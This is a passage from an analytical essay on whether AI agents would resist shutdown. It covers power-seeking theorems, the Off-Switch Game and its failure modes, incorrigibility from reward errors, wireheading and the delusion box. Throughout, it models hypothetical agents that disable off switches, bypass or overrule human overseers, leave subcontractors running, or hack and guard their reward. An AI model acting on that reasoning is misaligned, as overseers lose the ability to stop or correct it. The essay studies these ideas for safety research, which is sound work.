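          └── workshop
```

The robot has four exits, three leading to rooms and one to shutdown, and it can't come back once it has taken one. It then receives the same reward at every step. The rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, one for each exit, but we don't know which exit has which, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible assignments. Because the robot maximizes its average reward over an endless future, it always takes the exit with the 4. That exit leads to shutdown in 6 of the 24 assignments and to a room in the other 18.

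Turner and colleagues' proof relies on swapping rewards. For any assignment of rewards that makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward with that of one of the rooms produces an assignment that makes that room best.

| Assignment | Shutdown | Library | Garden | Workshop | Where the robot goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | shutdown |
| Swap with library | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | library |
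| Swap with garden | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | garden |
| Swap with workshop | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | workshop |

For every assignment that favours shutdown, there are therefore three that favour staying on. Shutdown would be best in one assignment out of a hundred if there were 99 rooms, and in half of them if there were one room. The robot has no survival drive in any of these cases. It tends to stay on because it is on in most of the places it could end up.

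Their Theorem 6.13 covers more complicated environments. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes that an agent could reach. If swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, then at least as many assignments of reward favour the larger set as favour the smaller. A corollary is that agents of this kind tend not to stay forever in any one given state. A robot can pause in the middle of a room and then move on, but it can't move on from permanent shutdown, so the only way not to stay there is never to enter. Turner and colleagues apply this to *Pac-Man* with its usual scoring removed. For most rewards, avoiding the ghosts is better, because the player can reach thousands of outcomes by staying alive and only one by dying at once.

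"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines *power* as how well an agent can do from a given state, averaged over many possible rewards. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently off averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two permanent states averages 2/3, and with three to choose from, the average is 3/4. But the option with more power isn't always best. In one of the paper's examples, a route that keeps three destinations open has more power than a shorter route to two of them, yet the shorter route is best two times out of three.

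### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to agents that follow an optimal policy in a world with finitely many states and can always see which state they are in. It also assumes that they care only about long-run average reward. An agent that gives more weight to early rewards might choose shutdown because it is the quickest way to get a decent reward. Shutdown must also be permanent, so the theorem doesn't cover a robot that is only off until its owner restarts it each morning.

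The most important assumption here is that all the reshuffled rewards count equally. In the hallway, this makes being off as likely as any room to have the reward of 4. But the agents that Martin and colleagues studied get exactly zero for being off, so if every room gives a negative reward, shutdown is best no matter how many rooms there are. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to specify a good one. They think it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage the agent to seek power.

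"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" warns that trained agents are rarely optimal, that most real tasks let the agent see only part of the world, and that its results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. Irregular chance events also complicate the argument. If the garden door leads to the garden nine times out of ten and to the cellar otherwise, simply swapping the garden and shutdown no longer works.

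Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that they are too narrow, because they assume goals that add up rewards over time and particular kinds of environment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's independent regions are one such environment. A theorem with such assumptions can't by itself support a claim about almost any goal in almost any situation, but it can still show that the informal argument holds in a clear case.

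### Systems without a goal about the future

Not every capable system has to have a goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks why a machine couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to, just as most of our technology now does its job without wanting to. He calls this a fair concern and sets it aside. Tarsney answers that people will choose to build systems that pursue goals, because a machine that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour and so be worth a lot of money. That seems right, though it makes the first premise a prediction about what people will buy.

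Boudry objects that the argument relies too heavily on an analogy between AI and living organisms. The four premises don't depend on that analogy, but his advice to write goals that hold only while the system is running is relevant to the first premise. An agent with such a goal places no value on anything that happens after it is off, so lost games or undelivered parcels give it no reason to avoid shutdown. Bostrom's version already excludes such agents, since their goals don't extend into the future in the way he requires.

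Richard Loosemore (2014) objects more broadly in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that Omohundro's predictions apply only to one kind of design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. Such a system stores explicit statements about the world, calculates expected utility from them and acts on the result. The frightening scenarios also assume that the system ignores its engineers when they tell it its reasoning has gone wrong, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks an intelligent machine would contradict itself by acting this way, because it would know that its information changes and that its probabilities may be wrong. He concludes that Omohundro's analysis is moot.

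His alternative is a *swarm relaxation* system, in which many simple parts adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints as well as they can. No single goal statement controls the system. He says that nobody has built a general intelligence of the logical kind, while about seven billion human beings are general intelligences of the swarm relaxation kind.

Human beings are a poor test because evolution did give them a survival drive. The charge of contradiction is also overstated. A weather forecaster knows that her forecasts are sometimes wrong and still takes an umbrella when she expects rain. An agent can likewise doubt its own reasoning and still judge that staying on will probably serve its goal better. The argument doesn't depend on the logical design either. Omohundro said in his talk that he didn't care whether a system used neural networks or theorem provers, as long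 as it took the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Tarsney gives a current example, in which a user sets an objective, a language model draws up a plan and a larger system carries it out. The language model is much closer to Loosemore's swarm than to his logical machine.

Loosemore has a better case against assuming that an AI would be single-minded. A system that weighs many constraints at once might treat its engineers' protest as one of those constraints, and stop. The argument from circular preferences, which was supposed to rule out such systems, is also disputed. Tarsney works with agents that maximise expected utility, but he doubts that any sufficiently optimised agent must do so.

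*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues against a related idea, that a rational agent will try to keep its goals from changing. Bostrom thought this was more fundamental than survival. Even if the argument succeeds, the reason to stay on remains mostly intact, because the coffee robot needs only the goal it has when someone tries to switch it off.

### Whether staying on advances the goal

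Gallow's main criticism concerns the second premise. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks what she would choose if we knew nothing about her desires. She would have no reason to survive if, for example, her only goal were to die and she could do so at once. More generally, whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second.

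The argument is about most goals, so a few strange exceptions don't refute it. Gallow therefore draws Sia's desires at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. He proves that, given any two acts, she is then equally likely to prefer either one. This seems to directly contradict Turner and colleagues, who found a tendency to stay on.

The hallway example shows why both can be right. Suppose the robot can either shut down or let a die roll send it to one of the three rooms at random. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4 as before, being off beats the average of the three rooms whenever its reward is 3 or 4. The robot therefore prefers to stay on in 12 of the 24 assignments, compared with 18 when it could choose its own room. So for randomly chosen goals, staying on is more likely to be the better option because the agent can choose what to do afterwards. Gallow also finds a bias towards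 choices that allow more choices later when decisions are made in several stages, but he adds that this is not the same as a bias towards survival. For example, a robot that can stay on only by standing in a locked cupboard has no more choices than one that is off.

Gallow finds another bias, towards acts that leave less to chance. In one example with three acts, Sia chooses the most predictable about 38 percent of the time and the least predictable about 29 percent. This bias may favour shutdown because, as Gallow points out, the future could be harder to predict with Sia in it if she is a new and disruptive kind of agent. If each door in the hallway led at random to one of thousands of rooms, all three doors would have nearly the same expected reward. Shutdown would then be best for about half of all random goals, up from a quarter.

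Even a quarter is a large share of exceptions for a claim about almost any goal. Gallow shows that when Sia can also have desires about what she does and how she does it, she has at least a 12.5 percent chance of choosing each of four options. The claim holds for almost any goal only if the agent can reach a great many outcomes and control which one it gets.

Tarsney reaches a similar view with a different model. His agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, with random utilities assigned to the final outcomes. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But no suitable measure of power ranks every pair of options, so we often can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it seeks power. For example, a power-seeking robot might choose either a bigger battery or a faster processor. Predictions are more reliable for agents with a good chance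 of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because that power would let them bring about almost any outcome they like.

However, nobody chooses a delivery robot's goals at random. Gallow mentions that training a system for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task, but he sets this aside too. That point helps the second premise a great deal. A random goal may have nothing to do with what the machine can do, but a robot trained to deliver parcels, if it has a goal at all, probably has one that its deliveries advance. The design of ordinary machines seems to me to support the second premise better than any count of possible rewards does.

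It is also unclear what it means to "advance" a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning requires an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support his conclusions about the danger of AI. On one account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, but the account doesn't specify what alternative to compare the act with. By staying on, the coffee robot may raise the chance of coffee from 10 percent to 90 if nobody else is at home, but only from 90 to 91 if a second robot is waiting. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists a case where self-destruction serves the goal better, because a weaker AI makes room for a stronger one with the same goals.

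### Whether the agent understands the switch

An agent can't take shutdown into account if it doesn't know what its off switch does. Bostrom expects systems to overcome this as they improve, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar point with chess. We can predict that a program that plays much better than we do will win, even though we can't predict its next move.

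Turner and colleagues consider agents that haven't learned how their world works. In one example, an agent can choose from an astronomically large number of actions, and only two lead to good outcomes. An optimal agent would go straight to the better outcome, but an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find either. Similarly, a cleaning robot that has never seen anyone use its off switch may let a person press it without reacting, and we could infer little from this about what the robot would do once it understood the switch.

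### A reason and a decisive reason

A reason to stay on is decisive only if it outweighs everything else the agent cares about, since something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take, and he might fail.

Some people reply that acquiring money and technology would have little downside for a superintelligent machine. Gallow answers that a downside is just something the agent doesn't want, so assuming there is little downside means assuming something about the agent's desires, which we said we knew nothing about.

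This objection is strong against the claim that machines will seize resources, but weaker against the claim that they will stay on, because a running program continues by default until somebody turns it off.

Most agents also have more than one goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes claims about what would make an agent more likely to achieve a goal from claims about what the agent will do. The second kind is much harder to establish, because agents with several goals are not always willing to sacrifice the others for one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about nation-states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor, perhaps because they place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

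Suppose that fetching coffee is worth 10 to the robot, and that it could certainly dodge when its owner reaches for the off switch. The coffee gives it a reason worth 10 to stay on. If it also cares about its owner's wishes, and counts ignoring them as a loss of 40, it lets him turn it off. If it counted the loss as only 8, it would dodge. It would also dodge if the loss were still 40 but the errand were worth 10,000. A modest concern for other people's wishes therefore protects them only when the robot has little to gain by ignoring them.

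Omohundro defined drives as tendencies that something can counteract. He and his critics disagree mostly about how often builders will fail to counteract them or will do so too weakly. Tarsney, who defends part of the argument, says it is unclear whether removing unwanted tendencies from artificial agents will be hard.

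## When an agent would expect to gain nothing by continuing

The coffee robot loses its reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. An agent can also lose its reason to stay on if its task turns out to be impossible, the deadline passes, another machine would do the work better, or the agent expects to do harm by its own standard.

An agent that expects to gain nothing by continuing is merely indifferent to shutdown, but even the slightest disadvantage to running is then enough to make it stop. However, an agent is rarely certain that the benefit of continuing is exactly zero.

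### When the task is done

Suppose an agent has built a machine and is 99 percent sure that it has succeeded. It values success at 1 and failure at 0. It could run a check that would catch half of any remaining mistakes in time to fix them, raising its chance of success to 99.5 percent, so the check is worth 0.005. The agent keeps working if running the check takes away 0.001 of value, and stops if it takes away 0.01. If running the check takes away nothing, the agent has no reason to stop.

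The gain comes entirely from fixing mistakes. As Bostrom notes, information that will never affect an agent's decisions has no value to the agent, unless it values knowledge for its own sake. An agent that could no longer repair the machine would gain nothing from inspecting it again.

Suppose that each further check halves the remaining doubt:

| Check | Chance of success afterwards | Gain from this check |
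|---|---|---|
| first | 99.5% | 0.005 |
| second | 99.75% | 0.0025 |
| third | 99.875% | 0.00125 |
| fourth | 99.9375% | 0.000625 |

If the agent loses 0.001 on each check, it runs three checks and stops, because it would lose more than it gained on the fourth. If it lost a thousandth as much per check, it would run thirteen. It would also run thirteen if success were a thousand times more valuable. The number of checks grows slowly as the loss per check shrinks, but it has no limit if the loss is zero.

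Bostrom argues that a limited goal need not produce limited behaviour. In his example, an agent's final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification. It can then keep running more tests and acquiring the resources to do so. Each test is less useful than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

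The argument requires that testing not reduce anything the agent values. Real tests use electricity and wear out equipment, but an agent whose utility function counts only paperclips ignores an electricity bill that somebody else pays. Designers who want the agent to stop must include the bill in its utility function. They could also count any chance of success above 99 percent as complete success. Past that point, another check would add nothing, and even the smallest running cost would make the agent stop.

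The wording of the goal matters too. An agent that wants to *have made* 32 paperclips can finish, but one that wants 32 paperclips *to exist* still has to protect them from theft and rust. As in the factory and desert example, it could draw on resources from elsewhere, and Bostrom suggests ever stronger defences as one use for them.

### Impossible tasks and missed deadlines

An agent can rarely be certain that its task is impossible. Suppose a robot is looking for a lost parcel worth 10 and estimates that another hour of searching has a one in a thousand chance of finding it, so the hour has an expected value of 0.01. The robot gives up if the electricity for that hour costs 0.05, but keeps looking if its solar panels make the electricity free. Even if it became certain that the parcel no longer existed, with free electricity it would be indifferent between searching and stopping.

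An agent with a sufficiently valuable goal may go on long after a person would have given up. Most people would call one chance in a thousand hopeless, but if the parcel were worth a million, an hour with that chance of success would be worth 1,000, and the robot would have a good reason to spend it.

A deadline sets a clearer limit. If parcels count only when they arrive by noon, a delivery at 12:01 adds nothing, however many parcels are still in the van. The robot might still be uncertain whether its clock is fast, which brings back the problem of checking.

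Tim Tyler's *Stopping Superintelligence* describes a dilemma about such time limits. If an agent cares about the world after its switch-off date, it has a reason to arrange that world in advance, perhaps by building other machines to carry on. If it doesn't care, it has no reason to avoid leaving a mess. An agent that values nothing after 2100 won't properly protect the environment of 2101 from its waste. Tyler compares this to a theory of ageing in which natural selection pushes the effects of harmful genes into later life. The mess is probably manageable for a robot that works until noon, because it can't leave much behind.

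### When another system would do better

The faulty delivery robot in the earlier example shut itself down because it expected to deliver 20 parcels while a replacement would deliver 25. This assumed that only one of them could work. If both could, they would deliver 45 between them, and the faulty robot should stay on. A better machine therefore gives an agent a reason to stop only if the agent is in its way, for instance because they share one charging point. (If the better machine is an improved version of the agent itself, the agent also has to consider whether the new version will keep the same goal.)

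An agent can also give up part of itself. Bostrom observes that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence, and may prefer less of it if thinking uses a lot of resources. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. It then digests part of its own brain because it no longer needs that part, though it still needs the rest of its body.

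An agent that has delegated its work gives up very little by shutting down, because the value it assigns to shutting down includes everything its helpers will achieve afterward. Its shutdown is also less useful to people who want the work to stop. Tyler warns that a machine may build helpers or hire subcontractors, and that after it turns itself off, its operators may be left with a large number of them still doing the original job.

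### Tyler's machines that accept being stopped

Tyler discusses machines that stop at a set time, when asked, or when they have finished a task, and he thinks all of these have similar solutions. He first considers an objection that Omohundro attributes to Carl Shulman. Even a small doubt about whether it should switch itself off could keep a machine running if switching off wrongly would be a very large loss. For example, a one in a million chance of losing a billion units of utility is an expected loss of 1,000 units.

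Tyler replies that the designers can set the value of being off so that it always equals the expected value of being on. The machine then loses nothing if it switches off by mistake, so its doubts make no difference. This is a good answer to the objection as stated, but a machine that values both states equally also has no reason to protect its off switch.

He takes the definition of "off" more seriously. If designers define "off" as taking no positive action after a certain date, the machine may destroy itself to make sure it stays off. Nobody could then reuse it, and if it used a nuclear bomb, the side effects would be considerable.

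Tyler's main remedy is to put the machine into a *quiescent state* before anyone switches it off. In this state, its utility depends on not doing the things that gave it utility before. A gold-mining machine would then gain utility from no mining taking place, so it would have a reason to call off its subcontractors. He adds that the machine should count any machines it has built as parts of itself, and that operators shouldn't let it run for long without turning it off and inspecting it. He admits that people will be reluctant to do this with a very useful machine.

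The quiescent state may bring back the paperclip problem in a new form. If the machine's goal requires every subcontractor to have stopped, and it loses nothing by checking, it has a reason to keep looking for mines it failed to close.

### Expecting to do harm

Suppose the hospital's fundraising robot discovers that its phone calls reduce donations by annoying donors. It should stop calling, but it doesn't have to shut down to do so. Shutting down is better only if staying on does harm in itself or if the robot can't trust itself not to call, for instance because a fault makes it dial numbers at random. Similarly, Bostrom suggests that a world government unsure of its own stability might decline to develop weapons that would be disastrous if it fell apart.

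It is harder to decide when the agent doesn't know whether its next action would do harm but a person nearby does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this situation into a simple mathematical model. A robot wants whatever is best for a human, but it is uncertain how much she would value an action it has in mind. It moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, which bypasses the human.
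- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 0.4 chance of being worth +10 to a person and a 0.6 chance of being worth −10, and that she knows which it is.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
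| Let the human decide | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 | 4 |

If the robot were alone, it would switch itself off. With the human there, it does better by waiting for her decision, because she will allow the action if it is good and press the switch if it is bad. The robot has no survival drive, and nobody has told it to obey. It keeps its off switch working because her decision is evidence of whether the action is good.

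Swapping the probabilities gives a similar result. Acting is then worth 2, switching off is still worth 0, and waiting is worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if the robot is very confident that it is good.

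Waiting is the robot's best option only because her choice depends on the value of the action. If lightning, rather than a person, tripped the switch half the time, waiting would be worth −1 with the original probabilities and 1 with the swapped ones. The robot would switch itself off in the first case and disable the switch in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent that doesn't treat a press of the switch as evidence about its own estimates will probably have an incentive either to preserve itself or to switch itself off.

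The model also includes no penalty for asking the human. If she were asleep and waking her reduced the payoff by 5, waiting would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

### When the human makes mistakes

People press the wrong button, misunderstand proposals and change their minds. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. With the original probabilities, waiting is worth

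0.4 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.6 × 10 × *e* = 4 − 10*e*.

At an error rate of 10 percent, waiting is worth 3, so the robot waits. Above 40 percent, waiting is worth less than 0, so the robot switches itself off. With the swapped probabilities, the limit is also 40 percent, but the robot acts without asking above it. When a robot can't trust the human's judgement, it follows its own best guess, which may be to act or to shut down.

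Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern with a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. They give the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car can determine what it should do and the toddler can't.

A robot that is certain of an action's value has nothing to learn from its human overseer and will wait for her decision only if she never errs. If it is sure the action is worth 10 and she would wrongly stop it 1 percent of the time, waiting is worth 9.9, so it acts. Designers could keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but it would then do less useful work, and the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

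*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example adapted from Russell to show how little human error a confident robot may tolerate. A robot assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks and Alice never errs, she approves 90 percent of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only 0.5 more than booking without asking.

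Rob gains only half a point by asking. Alice's answer may not match her real preference, because she is lying or deceiving herself, or Rob may mishear her. If the probability of such an error is *e*, the value of asking drops to 40.5 − 41*e*, and Rob does better to book without asking once *e* is above about 1.2 percent. If Rob were more confident, an even smaller error rate would make asking the worse choice.

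Neth argues that a robot that defers gives up the option of hearing "no" and booking anyway. Rob may therefore prefer not to defer, even though free information shouldn't make a decision worse. At an error rate of 2 percent, listening and then choosing is worth 40, the same as not asking, because Rob would book whatever she said.

Some agents might refuse even free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never hurts agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. Neth points out that an agent which gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. An agent that suspects it might update incorrectly can also have reason to avoid evidence. The second case seems likely to be common, because perfect updating takes more computation than any realistic machine could manage.

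One reply to Neth is that an agent should sometimes overrule a person who is making a mistake. He agrees that this can be reasonable if the agent starts with sensible beliefs about what people want. But the Off-Switch Game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify people's preferences correctly in advance, and giving the agent the right starting beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth also considers the reply that failures to defer might be rare. He sees no good reason to think that misleading answers are rare, and even one failure could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible.

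*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds that people may be unable to rank their options at all, perhaps because they have several aims. The robot then learns less from a press of the switch than it does in the original model.

### A robot that can find out for itself

In the Off-Switch Game, the robot can learn what the human wants only by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what she wanted and then choose.

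With the original probabilities, suppose the robot can find out whether the action is worth +10 or −10, but investigating reduces the expected value by 0.5. Disabling the switch and investigating is then worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. Waiting for the human is worth 4, so the robot waits. But if her delay reduces the value of waiting by 1, to 3, investigating becomes the better choice. The robot would then act if it found that the action was good and switch itself off if it found that it was bad, without anyone telling it to. This would be harmless if the robot learned correctly.

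Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes what could happen if it didn't. The post explains an objection to Russell's research programme at Berkeley from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. In its example, designers try to build a machine that learns what people want, but they get the learning rule slightly wrong, and the machine ends up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. At first it doesn't know the colour, so it has something to learn from people. Once it has found out, it has no further use for them or for its off switch.

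Russell answered that learning human preferences is still progress, since a rule for learning them is much easier to write than the preferences themselves. He compared it to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. He also maintained that the machine would eventually let itself be shut off, for the reasons in the original paper. Yudkowsky agreed that the learning rule would be simpler, but denied that this helps with shutdown. He argued that if the rule is wrong, the machine's best course is to extract the information from people and then pursue the wrong goal.

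Yudkowsky seems to have the stronger argument when the learning rule is flawed. A machine with a correct rule becomes more certain of what people really want and so resists them only when they are mistaken, but with a flawed rule it becomes just as certain of something else and cannot tell that it is wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise limits the Off-Switch Game's result to agents with well-founded uncertainty about their goal and a correct model of the people they learn from.

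### A robot that knows more than the human

A robot may also have good reason to bypass a person who makes no mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, gives the example of an assistant helping a user delete files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

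| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, their average rises to 1.75, although the assistant has taken some decisions away from her.

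The assistant could solve this by telling her which code it has. Garber and colleagues confirm that she can make every decision if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. But more limited fixes, such as letting the two exchange a few messages or giving the human more information, sometimes mean that the assistant asks less often under the best plan.

### Errors in the robot's own goal

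Operators most need an off switch when something has gone wrong with the machine, and the Off-Switch Game assumes that nothing has gone wrong with the way the robot represents the human's preferences. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when a programmer makes a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the game, in which a machine tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows.)

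In Carey's example, a safe action is always worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half. The robot knows these odds, and the human can tell it which case applies. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its reward formula and calculates the −50 as +54. The faulty robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it prefers the risky action whatever the human tells it.

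A faulty robot meets the bad case 5 percent of the time, and the human loses 2.5 on average as a result. She can never gain more than 2, so she would be better off without the robot. An off switch that the robot may choose to obey doesn't help, because the faulty robot still expects more from continuing. If the designers hard-code the robot to stop when told, she can recommend the safe action and order any robot that ignores her to shut down. She then gets 1 from each working robot and 0 from each faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

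The hard-coded switch fails if the robot can find a way around it. Carey considers giving the robot a large reward for being off. This stops the faulty robot, but it also makes the nine working robots shut themselves down, so the human gets nothing. The working robots are the clearest case here of machines with no fault and no survival drive switching themselves off, and they do so only because their designers set the reward for being off too high.

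He then tries something close to Tyler's proposal, which sets the reward for being off equal to what the robot would expect from continuing once it reaches the switch. Whether the robot avoids the switch then depends on minor details. It lets the human stop it if going around the switch takes slightly more effort, but goes around if it could reuse the switch's parts for something slightly useful. Keeping the robot exactly indifferent at every moment doesn't solve this, because its values would then often not determine which action it should take.

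Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small, separate module whose code engineers can verify, and that the rest of the system should have some slight incentive to keep it. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* replies that the problem is real, but that every method can fail if implemented wrongly and that this problem did not make researchers give up on the framework. That is a fair defence of the research programme, but a weaker defence of relying only on the robot's uncertainty to make it accept shutdown, because the same programming error that makes shutdown necessary can also remove the robot's reason to obey.

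*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes ranking deference to human commands above the agent's other values, so that its willingness to stop doesn't depend on how much it has left to learn. It also argues that accepting shutdown and benefiting people are logically independent, so a robot that always stops when told may still do nothing useful while it is on.

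## Agents that can set their own reward

The nine working robots in Carey's example shut themselves down because their designers had set the reward for being off too high. A more capable robot might set its own reward. If it earns a point per parcel and can change the counter that records its points, it could enter the highest possible number and ignore the parcels. Some people expect every sufficiently clever reward maximiser to end up like this, with its reward at the maximum and nothing left to do. Such an agent might seem to have no reason to keep running.

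Researchers use the term *wireheading* for when an agent secures high reward by controlling the reward signal instead of doing the task. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) traces the name to rats that neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

### The Lebowski theorem

The best-known version of the argument began as a tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who wrote that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. The blogger Jason Kottke quoted the "tongue-in-cheek" tweet in *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, and Handelman (2018) shared it that April in *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’*. Kottke later added a precursor from Stanisław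 Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which a smart machine first considers whether it is easier to do a task or to get out of it.

The tweet gave no proof of its "theorem", but people use it as a serious argument that advanced AI won't be catastrophic. A post also called *The Lebowski Theorem* argues that a machine clever enough to kill everyone to make paperclips would find it easier to bribe somebody to change its source code, or to aim gamma rays at its own memory and set its utility counter to the maximum.

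The argument assumes that the machine wants reward and prefers to avoid effort. A machine that wants paperclips will judge a change to its reward by how many paperclips result, so raising its paperclip counter without making any paperclips would count as a failure. Effort doesn't reduce reward unless the designers include a penalty for it, so an agent with free electricity prefers a hard task worth 2 units of reward to an easy one worth 1. Such an agent hacks its reward because hacking yields the most reward, even if the hack takes hard work, and this motive gives it no reason to rest afterwards.

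### Idle, off or on guard

An agent that has set its reward to the maximum of 1 per step might stay on but idle, switch itself off, or stay on and guard the reward signal.

If it adds up reward over time, it loses by going off. At a discount of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100, and being off is worth 0. Idling is good enough only if the signal is perfectly safe, or if guarding it would cost more reward than it saves. Suppose instead that there is a 1 percent chance at each step that somebody repairs the counter and the agent never earns anything again. The value of idling drops to

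1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.

If guarding the counter cuts the risk to 0.1 percent, the value rises back to about 91. The agent has no better use for its time, since doing its intended task can't raise a reward that is already at the maximum. The gain from guarding depends heavily on how much the agent discounts future reward. It is about 0.7 with a discount factor of 0.9, but only about 0.02 with a factor of 0.5.

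If an agent needs to see the maximum reward only once, later readings add nothing. Once it has seen that maximum, it is indifferent to shutdown, and even a tiny penalty for running would make it stop.

An agent would also shut itself down if its best possible reward is zero, as with the itch that a button relieves, and hacking its reward carries any risk of failure.

| What the agent wants | Situation after the hack | What it does |
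|---|---|---|
| The largest total, with a maximum of 1 | The signal is perfectly safe | stays on and can idle |
| The largest total, with a maximum of 1 | The signal could fail, and guarding is cheap | stays on and guards it |
| One reading of 1 | It has had the reading | is indifferent |
| The largest total, with a maximum of 0 | The signal could fail | shuts itself down |

Bach's joke describes the first row. The idea that a wireheading machine would then turn itself off needs one of the last two.

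### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines these choices for idealised agents modelled on AIXI. Each agent has a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's senses. The box at first passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it at any step to show whatever the agent likes.

They compared four agents:

- The *reinforcement-learning agent* adds up a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of what it observes.
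- The *goal-seeking agent* wants to observe that it has reached a goal, which can happen only once, and prefers to do so early.
- The *prediction-seeking agent* gets a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The *knowledge-seeking agent* wants to rule out as many theories of the world as possible.

Ring and Orseau argue that the first three will all use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent programs it to show a reward of 1 forever. It may doubt that the box exists, so they work out how confident it has to be. Let P be the probability it gives to the box being real, and r its average reward without the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Even if we generously assume that the agent would earn the full 1 in any world without a box, not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

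P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that earns 0.5 by honest work switches once it is 67 percent sure of the box, and one that earns 0.9 switches once it is 91 percent sure. Doing well at the real task delays the switch but doesn't prevent it.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence that the box is real before using it, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If honest work takes ten steps and faking the right observations takes two, the agent uses the box once it assigns more than a 1 in 256 chance to the box being real. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to show something dull that it can always predict.

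The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box, since it can't learn about the outside world from observations it chose itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that it might be the best basis for a general AI. It would keep observing the world, but an agent whose only goal is to learn has no particular reason to do the tasks people give it.

They compare using the box to human drug use. The reinforcement-learning agent has to fake only its reward, so it can still reason and see what is going on around it, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their view of the world, which blinds them.

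### When someone can rewrite the agent

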